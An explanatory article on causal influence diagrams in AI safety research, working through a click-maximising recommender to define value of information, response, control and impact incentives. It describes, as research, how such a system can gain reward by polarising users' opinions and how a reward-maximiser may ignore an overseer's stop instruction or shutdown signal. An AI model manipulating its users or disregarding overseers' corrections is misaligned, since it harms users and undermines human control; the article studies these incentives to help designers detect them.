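# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to control observations and users

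## What a causal influence diagram is and how to draw one

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes stand for decisions and others for the quantities those decisions should maximise. AI safety researchers draw CIDs to work out what a machine learning system would have an incentive to do, often before anyone has trained it. Much of this work concerns influence over people. A system whose reward depends on a person's behaviour can sometimes get more reward by changing the person.

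Content recommendation is the standard example. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that selects posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. Rewarding clicks encourages both, so we need a diagram to distinguish them by showing how a post leads to a click, including whether it does so by changing the user's opinions.

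Influence diagrams began as an aid for people making decisions. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) present them as something a computer can process and a person without technical training can read. Since 2019, researchers have also used them to predict how a trained system will behave. They write down the objective and the environment, compute which behaviour scores best, and treat the answer as a forecast of what training will produce. This approach is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the system's internals. However, it assumes the system is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) put it in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, and they call the resulting predictions imperfect. A weak or half-trained system may never find the behaviour that the diagram predicts.

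Causal influence diagrams combine influence diagrams and causal models, which have separate histories. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the influence diagram to the mid-1970s, when it replaced unwieldy decision trees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the causal models that give the arrows their present meaning. In *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), he judged that the early diagrams had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because they lacked formal underpinning. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter brought the two traditions together in the 1990s, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a version with explicit functions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind then began using the graph to identify a system's incentives in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019).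 Carey and others at Oxford joined the work, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues extended it to several agents at once in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

### A recommender with three variables

For example, a platform might show each user one post, D, which is either balanced or polarising. The post can affect the user's opinion, O, which is either moderate or extreme. Whether the user then clicks is U, which depends on the user's opinion and also directly on the post.

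```
 post D  ─────▶  opinion O  ─────▶  click U
    │                                  ▲
    └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

Everitt and colleagues draw the same graph for political and apolitical posts. Suppose 10% of users start with extreme opinions, a balanced post leaves that share unchanged, and a polarising post raises it to 60%.

| Post | Extreme users afterwards | Click probability, moderate user | Click probability, extreme user | Expected clicks per user |
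|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Polarising | 60% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The last column is a weighted average. For the balanced post it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, and for the polarising post 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70. The polarising post gets more clicks even though moderate users, who make up 90% of the audience at the start, prefer the balanced post.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

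A structural causal model turns the table into something one can experiment on. It has endogenous and exogenous variables. The endogenous variables, here D, O and U, are the ones the modeller wants to reason about. Each has a function that sets its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and from one exogenous variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another, and their values together determine those of the endogenous variables.

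For the recommender, suppose that 10% of users are already extreme, 50% are persuadable and 40% are steadfast. A user ends up extreme if they already were, or if they are persuadable and see the polarising post. Clicks also depend on a random number from 1 to 10 for each user, which represents mood, haste and so on. A moderate user clicks on a balanced post if the number is 5 or lower and on a polarising post if it is 4 or lower. The cut-offs for an extreme user are 3 and 9. These functions reproduce the table exactly.

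An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. Suppose the platform picks each user's post by coin flip. Users are six times as likely to be extreme after seeing the polarising post as after seeing the other one, so six in seven of the users observed to be extreme saw the polarising post. The click rate among all users observed to be extreme is about 0.81. If someone instead set every user's opinion to extreme, do(O = extreme), the coin flip would be unaffected, half of the users would see each post, and the click rate would be 0.60. The rates differ because observing an extreme opinion gives evidence about which post the user saw, while setting the opinion gives none.

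Counterfactual questions concern how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. For example, if a user saw the balanced post, stayed moderate and did not click, we can ask whether they would have clicked on the polarising one. Hammond and colleagues set out Pearl's three steps for answering this. The first is to use the observations to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. This user was not already extreme, so they are persuadable with probability 5/9, and their number lies between 6 and 10. The second step is to intervene on the post, changing it to the polarising one. The third is to work out the consequences with the updated probabilities. A steadfast user with such a number would still not click, while a persuadable one would turn extreme and click unless the number was 10. The probability that this user would have clicked is therefore 5/9 × 4/5,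 or 4/9.

The incentive tests also need a nested counterfactual, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under another action while the rest of the model follows the actual action. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. The nested counterfactual is how students would score if the lecture were not online but attendance fell to what it would be if it were. In the recommender example, a persuadable user whose number is 7 turns extreme and clicks when shown the polarising post. If the same user saw the polarising post but held the opinion they would have had after the balanced post, they would be moderate, with a cut-off of 4, and would not click. The polarising post therefore caused this user's click only by changing their opinion. The notation $U_{O_d}$ means the value of U when O takes the value it would have had under action d.

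Dawid (2014) prefers an approach to causality without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he regards as extra ingredients. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that the deterministic relationships are often hard to establish in practice. The recommender's table, for example, fits another model equally well. In that model, 60% of users are extreme after seeing the polarising post, regardless of their earlier views, so some extreme users become moderate. This changes the answer for the user above from 4/9 to 12/25. Average click rates, including those in nested counterfactuals, are the same under both models because the exogenous variables are independent.

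### Decisions, utilities and information links

A CID is a directed acyclic graph (its arrows never form a loop) with three types of node. Chance nodes, usually drawn as circles, describe the environment. Decision nodes, usually squares, show where the system acts. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the numbers whose sum the system should maximize. In the recommender, post is the decision node, opinion is a chance node and click is the utility node.

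When the diagram describes a system in training, the utility node stands for the loss or reward that the developers specify. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. The diagram has no node for what the developers hoped for unless they put it into the reward. An arrow into the utility node marks a direct influence on its value, as *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) explains, but a variable without such an arrow can still matter through its effects on other variables. For example, the platform doesn't reward the system directly for extreme opinions, but the diagram has an arrow from opinion to click because opinions affect whether people click.

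An arrow into a decision node is called an information link. It means that the system knows the value of that variable when it acts, and a missing link means that it does not. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. Links run from the reported measurements to the answer, but none runs from sunshine, which the station does not record. There is also no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot see the sunshine either and so cannot grade an answer against it. The three-variable recommender has no information links, so it picks its post without any information. A fuller version by Everitt and colleagues includes the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions.

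To draw a diagram, one lists the variables and identifies which others directly affect each one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for the arrows: a standard template for the type of problem, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns the structure.

For an AI system, many of the arrows follow directly from how the designers built it and what they reward. Arrows involving human variables are harder to draw. In the discussion beneath Hammond, Everitt and colleagues' introduction, one commenter points out that an intervention has a definite effect only if there is a well-defined way to set the variable. "Show the polarising post" meets this condition, but "make the user's opinion extreme" doesn't until someone decides what counts as an extreme opinion and how to bring it about.

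Every arrow has to be causal, and a good statistical fit does not guarantee that. Suppose the polarising post made every reader extreme and the balanced post made every reader moderate. Opinion would then add no information beyond the post, so a graph without the arrow from opinion to click would fit the data perfectly but omit the post's effect on clicks through opinion. Everitt and colleagues construct pairs of diagrams that have identical probabilities under every policy, although only the diagram with the true causal arrows gives the right incentives. Older influence diagrams only had to meet a weaker causal condition, so one borrowed from that literature may need redrawing.

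### Policies, and what the graph settles without numbers

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is a CID with functions and probabilities specified for every node except the decisions. The decisions are left open for a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes, plus some private randomness if needed, to an action. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, so all the interventions and counterfactuals above apply to it. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

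Since the recommender observes nothing, its policy is a single number, the probability q of showing the polarising post. Expected clicks are 0.48 + 0.22q, which is largest at q = 1, so the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post every time. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to a single decision like this one, but that decision can also be the choice of an entire policy for a long sequence of actions.

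If we change two entries in the table so that extreme users click exactly as moderate users do, with probability 0.5 on a balanced post and 0.4 on a polarising one, the balanced post is the better choice and the system gains nothing by changing opinions. The graph is the same as before, so it cannot show that the recommender benefits from changing opinions, only that some recommender with this structure would. A diagram "admits" an incentive when at least one choice of functions and probabilities for it produces that incentive.

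A designer can rule out an incentive from the graph alone, without any data on users. If no arrow led from opinion to click, the system could gain nothing by changing opinions, whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues see both a strength and a weakness in working from the graph, because its conclusions hold when the quantities are unknown but don't help compare how strong two incentives are. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, likewise note that a graph can only distinguish having an incentive to respond from having none. Finer distinctions require the SCIM. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes PyCID, a Python library that computes optimal policies and checks for incentives directly in models with numbers.

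## Testing what the system would use and respond to

An information link shows what a system knows when it acts, but the system may have no use for some of that knowledge, and it would often gain from knowing more. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that a system has an "observation incentive" for a variable if learning its value before deciding would raise the best expected utility the system can attain. Readers can easily take this early term to mean that the system gains by influencing what it observes, which is a different matter with its own tests.

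In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues replaced the term "observation incentive" with "value of information", an older name from decision analysis that Howard defined in 1966. The group also introduced the response incentive, because the older test assumes the system has an observation that it may lack. A pilot whose altimeter has broken would fly better if they knew the altitude, so altitude has value of information. But if nothing else in the cockpit shows the altitude, the pilot cannot adjust to it, so there is no response incentive.

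Value of information on a hidden variable is still a useful warning because the system may infer the variable from what it observes, as the 2019 paper explains. If the diagram leaves out part of reality, the system may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

### What an observation is worth

In the next example, the recommender shows each user one post, about either sport or politics, and we ignore any effect on opinions. Each user is equally likely to prefer either topic, and clicks with probability 0.6 if the post matches their preference and 0.2 if it does not. The recommender cannot observe the preference, but it can observe a profile that matches the preference 80% of the time.

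```
 preference ──▶ profile ──▶ post ──▶ click
     │                                 ▲
     └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

Without the profile, any post matches the user's preference half the time, and expected clicks are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. With the profile, the best policy is to show the topic it indicates, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. A system that observed the preference directly would get 0.60.

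An observation is material if deleting its information link lowers the best attainable expected utility. The profile is material, since deleting its link costs 0.12 clicks per user. Value of information extends this to variables that the system does not observe. If $V^*$ is the best attainable expected utility, the value of information of X for a decision D is

$$V^*(\text{with } X \to D) - V^*(\text{without } X \to D),$$

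with every other information link left as it is. For the preference this is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. It would be 0.20 if the system had no profile, and a system that already saw the preference would gain nothing from the profile. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, such as the click, because a link from the click back to the post would create a loop.

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision D, meaning that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for at least one setting ε of the exogenous variables. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, the intervention happens after the policy is fixed, so the system cannot change its policy because of it.

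In the example, the only optimal policy is to show the post that matches the profile. When the profile names sport, for instance, a sport post gets 0.52 expected clicks and a politics post 0.28. The profile is accurate for 80% of users under each preference. This doesn't determine which users would have wrong profiles if their preferences changed, but at least 60% would have accurate profiles under both preferences. If one of these users preferred politics instead of sport, their profile would change, and so would the post. The preference therefore has a response incentive, even though the system never observes it.

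### How information travels through a graph

Those calculations needed every number in the model. The graphical tests need only the arrows. They rely on d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what we already know. It looks at each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks every intermediate variable on it. There are three patterns:

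- In a chain, such as preference → profile → post, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Once we know the profile, the preference gives no further information about which post the system will show.
- In a fork, such as profile ← preference → click, knowing the middle variable also blocks the path. For a given post, the profile helps to predict the click only until we learn the preference.
- In a collider, such as preference → click ← post, the path is blocked until we learn the middle variable or something downstream of it. If the system chose posts by coin flip, the post alone would reveal nothing about the preference. Yet among users who clicked on a sport post, 75% would prefer sport.

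A path is blocked if any pattern along it is blocked. A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set, whatever probabilities are assigned to the diagram. If any path stays open, at least one assignment of probabilities makes X and Y dependent given that set.

### The graphical tests

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect:

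$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision. In the recommender, the post blocks the path profile → post → click, but the path profile ← preference → click stays open, so the profile is requisite. If the system also observed the preference, this observation would block the remaining path and make the profile nonrequisite. In a similar example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends a calorie intake after observing a user's step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The estimate is nonrequisite because it cannot add information beyond the step count.

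For larger graphs, Everitt and colleagues describe a procedure an analyst can carry out by hand. The analyst marks the decision and all observations except X, and checks that a path of arrows leads from the decision to some utility node. The analyst then traces a route from that utility node towards X. The route may run against the arrows through unmarked nodes, and at any unmarked node it may turn and follow the arrows forwards. If it meets a marked node while going forwards, it may turn back against the arrows. If some route reaches X, the system may gain from observing X.

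The value of information theorem applies to any variable X that is not downstream of the decision. The diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite after a link from X to the decision is added, if there isn't one already.

Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from X to the decision. The recommender's diagram has no links to delete, so the path preference → profile → post remains and the diagram admits a response incentive on the preference, which agrees with the calculation above.

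Both theorems are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the test finds no incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce one. Completeness means that if the test finds a possible incentive, at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces it, so no test based on the graph alone could rule it out. The actual system may still lack the incentive, as the recommender would if its profiles were right only half the time.

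If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy does not respond to it. The soundness proof constructs one by taking any optimal policy and replacing each nonrequisite observation with a fixed value. Expected utility stays the same, because those observations have no bearing on the utility given everything else. The new policy is therefore also optimal, and it cannot respond to a variable that reached the decision only through those observations. Other optimal policies may still respond to that variable. For example, a recommender with two equally good posts could choose between them by the user's gender, and training on clicks would not discourage it.

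Completeness was harder to prove. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but they assumed that an observation must be useful if the utility depends on it. If users click more often on every post at weekends, by the same amount, the day of the week helps to predict clicks but never changes which post is best, so it has no value of information. Everitt and colleagues completed the proof by constructing, for any requisite observation, a model in which it does matter. In the simplest construction, the observation is a coin flip and the system gets a utility of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 1 with the observation and 0.5 without it. If the open path contains colliders, the system has to match a hidden bit instead. Each collider shows whether the two bits on either side of it differ. The system can work out the hidden bit by combining this information with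 X, but can only guess without X.

Only the test for response incentives requires the arrows to be causal. Suppose users instead adopt whatever interest their profile assigns them, so that the arrow runs from profile to preference, and the two still match 80% of the time. The probabilities and the values of information stay the same. But changing a user's preference would no longer change their profile, so the preference would have no response incentive.

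### Race and gender in grade prediction

*Agent Incentives* applies both tests to a university that predicts applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school and is rewarded for accuracy. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender has no effect on any of these.

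```
 race ──▶ high school ──▶ education ──▶ grade ──▶ accuracy
               │                                     ▲
               └──────▶ predicted grade ─────────────┘
                               ▲
                               │
                            gender
```

Gender is nonrequisite because it affects accuracy only through the prediction, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the predicted grade. High school is requisite because it gives information about education and therefore about the grade. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the model.

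This connects to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if, for any applicant, each possible decision would have had the same probability had the applicant's race been different. They showed that a decision can be unfair in this sense only if the attribute is a direct or indirect cause of it, as both race and gender are here. Everitt and colleagues go further and prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. In this example, a predictor can ignore gender and still be optimal, but depending on the numbers, it may have to respond to the effects of race to be optimal.

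Their remedy is to withhold the high school from the model, which changes the results as follows.

| Variable | Diagram admits value of information | Diagram admits a response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Race, model sees high school | No | Yes |
| Race, model does not see high school | Yes | No |
| Gender, in either case | No | No |

When the model sees the high school, race adds no information about the grade. Withholding the high school removes the path from race to the prediction, but knowing race would then improve the prediction. Everitt and colleagues warn that an input unexpectedly correlated with race could supply that information and bring the unfairness back. Withholding the high school can also reduce accuracy. Withholding the profile from the recommender would likewise remove the response incentive on the preference, but expected clicks would fall from 0.52 to 0.40.

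Counterfactual fairness also treats every path from the attribute to the decision alike, though some paths may be acceptable. The 2019 paper discusses a case in which Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that this was not discrimination, since gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. Everitt and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both consider this choice. One uses it to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other uses it as a proxy for gender, to covertly shift the balance of men and women. Both diagrams admit a response incentive on gender, because both contain the path gender → department → admission. They differ in value of information, because only the second university could gain by learning an applicant's gender. An outsider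 may not know which objective a university has, so this analysis is easier to apply to a machine learning system, whose developers choose its objective.

### When a response is desirable

Designers often want an AI system to have a response incentive. For example, they want it to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) note in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* that if a human overseer's corrective instruction cannot reach the decision through a material observation, some optimal policy ignores it.

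Giving the system access to an instruction is therefore not enough to make it comply. Suppose the platform's staff can tell the recommender to stop showing politics, for reasons unrelated to what users click on. An information link from this instruction to the post would be nonrequisite, because once we know the post, the instruction tells us nothing more about clicks. A system that maximizes clicks can ignore it. If the reward also depended on whether the post complied, the instruction would become requisite.

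A response incentive does not guarantee obedience either. The definition requires only that the action change in some case, so a system that always did the opposite of what its overseer asked would satisfy it. Everitt and colleagues suggest further research on how to make systems respond appropriately, which they call causal mechanism design.

### More than one decision

A real recommender chooses many posts in succession. One way to apply the single-decision tests is to hold all but one decision fixed, although the others might well change if the system received different information. Another is to treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that one can then no longer tell which action an incentive belongs to.

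van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, gave the first complete test for several decisions. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which one can order the decisions so that the best rule for each does not depend on which rules the system followed earlier. This always holds if the system remembers all its past observations and actions, and it holds for some forgetful systems too. The test deletes nonrequisite links one at a time. Each deletion can make another link nonrequisite, so one repeats the check until no such links remain, and the order makes no difference to the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen had shown in 2000 that links deleted in this way never carry useful information. The new theorem adds that if a link from a chance node survives, the observation has positive value in some model.

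The coin-flip construction does not prove this, because a later decision can make the earlier one's observation unnecessary. Suppose the final action should match a coin that both decisions can observe. The second decision can copy the coin, so the first does not need to observe it. Van Merwijk and colleagues prevent this by giving the second decision its own task, which is to report one bit of a hidden string along with that bit's position. The first decision determines which bit the second can observe, so the second can only be sure of a correct report if it gives the position that the first chose. The utility also rewards a match between that position and the coin, so the first decision needs to observe the coin. For longer sequences, the proof arranges such tasks in a tree.

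The theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past action. For example, suppose the platform shows two posts and earns reward only if both are about the same topic. The link from the first choice to the second passes the test, but remembering the first choice adds no reward because the system can decide in advance to show sport both times.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a model in which a human suggests an action at every step and an AI system makes the final choice. The test confirms that the suggestions can have positive value of information, which supports an earlier claim by Milli and colleagues that such a system can learn about the reward from the human's orders. PyCID now includes the test.

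Diagrams that are not soluble are harder to analyze. In one example from Carey and colleagues, the first decision is made after observing a coin flip, the second is made after observing only the first action, and the reward depends on whether the second action matches the coin. The diagram is not soluble because how much the first action reveals about the coin depends on the rule used to choose it. If the first action copies the coin, the second can always match the coin by copying the first. Without observing the first action, the second would match only half the time. Observing it therefore adds 0.5 to the expected reward, but no earlier graphical test could settle whether it might have any value.

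Lee and Bareinboim (2020) gave the most powerful test for such diagrams, a set of conditions that together show an observation to be useless. One condition is that, given the actions and the remaining observations, the outcome is independent of the rules used to choose those actions. Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for a broad class of diagrams. If it fails for every observation, and every decision and observation also passes the basic single-decision checks, then each observation is material in some model. Carey and colleagues leave open whether the other conditions are also necessary.

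These results for several decisions concern value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives to future work. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) presents a complete test for response incentives, but for a single decision.

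## Testing whether the system gains by influencing its users

Response incentives concern how the world influences the system's action. To find out whether a recommender gains by changing its users, we instead follow the arrows from its action to the user and from the user to the reward.

### What control of a variable would be worth

The value of control of a variable is how much the best attainable expected utility would rise if the system could set how that variable behaves. The system would replace the existing function for X with a new one, $g^X$, which may use only the same parents and exogenous variable as before. As Everitt and colleagues define it, control of X has positive value when the best replacement beats the existing function, $f^X$:

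$$\max_{g^X} V^*(g^X) > V^*(f^X).$$

Here $V^*(h)$ is the best expected utility the system can attain by choosing its policy when X follows the function h.

In the recommender with balanced and polarising posts, the best policy gets 0.70 clicks per user. A system that could also set opinions would make every user extreme and show them all the polarising post, getting 0.90 clicks per user. The value of control for opinion is therefore 0.20 clicks per user.

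A system can also gain from control that improves its information. The recommender in the earlier example chooses between sport and politics using a profile that is right 80% of the time. If it could make every profile accurate, expected clicks would rise from 0.52 to 0.60, even though the profile affects clicks only through the choice of post. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates this kind of incentive, for information, from incentives for direct control, and uses the term "intervention incentive" for positive value of control.

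Under the graphical test, a diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The minimal reduction is the diagram without links from nonrequisite observations. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and checking whether his newspaper has arrived. He would gain from controlling the weather and from making the forecast more accurate. The newspaper also has a path to the grass through his decision, but knowing whether it has arrived doesn't help him decide whether to water. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from the newspaper to his decision, and the newspaper has no value of control.

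As with response incentives, the criterion is sound because, whatever new function we give X, some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to a utility node, X doesn't affect utility under that policy, so the system could have done equally well with the original function.

Value of control doesn't depend on what the system can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if no move could make that happen. Value of control is still useful for showing what a system might start to influence if it gained new abilities, but it overstates the incentives that shape present behaviour.

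### What the system can gain through its own actions

An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that the system has. It is present on X, given observations o, if for some alternative action d

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid o] \quad \text{for every optimal policy } \pi^*.$$

Here U is total utility, and the left side uses the nested counterfactual introduced earlier. The condition is that, under every optimal policy, the system's expected utility would be different if X behaved as though the system had done d while everything else followed from what the system actually did.

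Everitt and colleagues also suggest imagining that the system has two copies of its decision, one affecting the world only through X and the other by every other route. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. X can be the utility node at the end of the path, so the click always qualifies. This test doesn't require the minimal reduction, because a directed path that starts at the only decision can't return to it through an information link.

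The soundness proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the system does, so giving it the value it would have had under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, X may change but utility does not. Either way, the two sides of the condition are equal. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing a model in which the action is 0 or 1 and every variable on the path copies the one before it. The best action is 1, which gives utility 1. If X took the value it would have had under action 0, utility would be 0.

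We can now add each user's starting opinion to the recommender's diagram.

```
 starting opinion ──▶ opinion ──▶ click
                         ▲          ▲
                         │          │
                       post ────────┘
```

The starting opinion has a path to the click, and it has value of control. If every user started out extreme, the polarising post would get 0.90 clicks instead of 0.70. But the post cannot change what users thought before they saw it, so no arrow leads from the post to the starting opinion, and there is no instrumental control incentive on that opinion. The opinion that users hold after seeing the post has both value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

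What counts as a starting opinion depends on which decision we analyze. The user's opinion before seeing a second post is partly the result of the first post. If we treat the whole sequence of posts as one decision, only the opinion before the first post is beyond the system's influence.

If we analyze the decisions separately, an incentive at one can depend on what the system does at another. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9-9, where a separate decision sets each digit. If the first decision sets 9, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the first decision sets 8, the second digit makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that hold whatever the other decisions do from those that hold only under some policies. The path test can still rule out both kinds of incentive on X at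 a given decision, if no path leads from that decision through X to a utility node when we treat the other decisions as chance nodes.

### How many clicks depend on changed opinions

To measure the incentive in the recommender, we keep the polarising post but give users the opinions they would have after a balanced post. Only 10% of users then hold extreme opinions, so expected clicks are 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same method gives the expected clicks for a balanced post shown to users who have the opinions a polarising post produces.

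| Post shown | Clicks, with opinions as after a balanced post | Clicks, with opinions as after a polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Polarising | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The optimal policy always shows the polarising post and gets 0.70 clicks. Without its effect on opinions it would get 0.45, so 0.25 of the utility comes from changing opinions. Since this is the only optimal policy, the condition holds and there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The first column shows that the polarising post would get 0.03 fewer clicks than the balanced one if neither changed anyone's opinion. Its overall advantage of 0.22 is therefore a gain of 0.25 from changing opinions minus a direct loss of 0.03.

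The condition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so we should also check which is larger. If moderate users instead click on the polarising post with probability 0.8 and extreme users with probability 0.5, the polarising post still gets more expected clicks per user than a balanced one, 0.62 against 0.48. But it would get 0.77 if it left opinions as a balanced post does. The change in opinions therefore lowers expected clicks by 0.15 per user, yet opinion still meets the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive.

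An instrumental control incentive also differs from intent. Carey's thesis discusses a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) that compares the system's policy with an alternative that does worse. The system intends to influence opinions if the alternative would do as well as the policy when combined with the same change in opinions. In the original example, the balanced post would then get only 0.38 clicks, far below the policy's 0.70, so the system does not intend to influence opinions in this sense. Carey adds a "subtractive" version, under which the system intends to influence opinions if its policy would no longer do better than the alternative without that influence. This condition holds in the example, because the policy would then get 0.45 clicks, compared with 0.48 for the balanced post. In the variant where changed opinions reduce clicks, neither kind of intent is present.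 Intent also depends on a model of the system's beliefs, which may differ from its actual environment.

### Side effects and impact incentives

A system can change its users greatly without gaining anything from the change. Suppose that every user, whatever their opinion, clicks on a polarising post with probability 0.6 and on a balanced one with probability 0.5. The best policy is still to show the polarising post, which raises the share of extreme users from 10% to 60%. But the click rate would be 0.6 with or without that change, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Carey gives a similar case, in which users already prefer to click on persuasive videos before their preferences have changed.

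Carey introduces impact incentives to cover such side effects as well as deliberate influence. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c,$$

where $X^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of X under policy π when the exogenous variables have the values ε. In words, any policy that gets the best result moves X, on average, more than c away from where the baseline would have left it.

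For the recommender, let the baseline be to show everyone the balanced post, and let the distance be 0 if a user's opinion is the same under the baseline and the optimal policy, and 1 if it differs. The persuadable half of the users would be moderate under the baseline but are extreme under the optimal policy. The average distance is therefore 0.5, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.5.

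| Variable | Value of control | Clicks gained through the variable | Average distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion, original example | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Opinion, when it does not affect clicks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if the decision has directed paths to both X and some utility node. The path to the utility node need not pass through X. If the decision affected no utility node, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy would not need to have any impact on X.

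The result depends on the baseline. If the platform had always shown polarising posts and we took that as the baseline, the average distance would be zero. The result also depends on facts about individual users that no experiment can reveal directly. In the alternative model from earlier, where 60% of users are extreme after a polarising post whatever they thought before, the average distance is 0.58 instead of 0.5, even though both models give the same share of extreme users after each post. Carey suggests comparing these overall distributions instead, since experiments can measure them.

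Researchers disagree about whether an analysis of incentives should include side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broad definition of influence incentives that includes them. It argues that leaving them out assumes accidental effects are generally more innocuous than effects that serve the objective. If the concern is harm to users, this favours the broad definition, because a user who becomes extreme by accident is just as extreme. But the distinction matters for predicting what a more capable system would do. If changing users' opinions increases clicks, a better optimizer will look for posts that change them further, whereas a side effect might grow, shrink or disappear as the system finds posts that get more clicks.

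Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on how we draw the diagram. Carey discusses Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole learner as one agent that maximizes reward, its influence on the future state of the world lies on a path to the reward and can be a means of getting more. If we draw only the part that picks the action, the estimate is the utility node and the effect on the future state becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both drawings, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward when the diagram classes it as a side effect.

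### Limits of the path test

The graph does not show how strong an incentive is, so the path from post to opinion to click looks the same whether it is worth 0.25 clicks or 0.001. Everitt and colleagues also concede that the analyst must already know the causal structure, so the test cannot settle the matter if nobody knows whether posts change opinions. They add that causal diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time. For instance, a post can affect a user's later opinions only if the user stays on the platform, but the diagram has one fixed set of arrows. Carey suggests that probability trees, which branch with each possible event, might suit such cases better. Carey also notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. With plenty of experimental data, it may be simpler to compute the relevant quantities directly.

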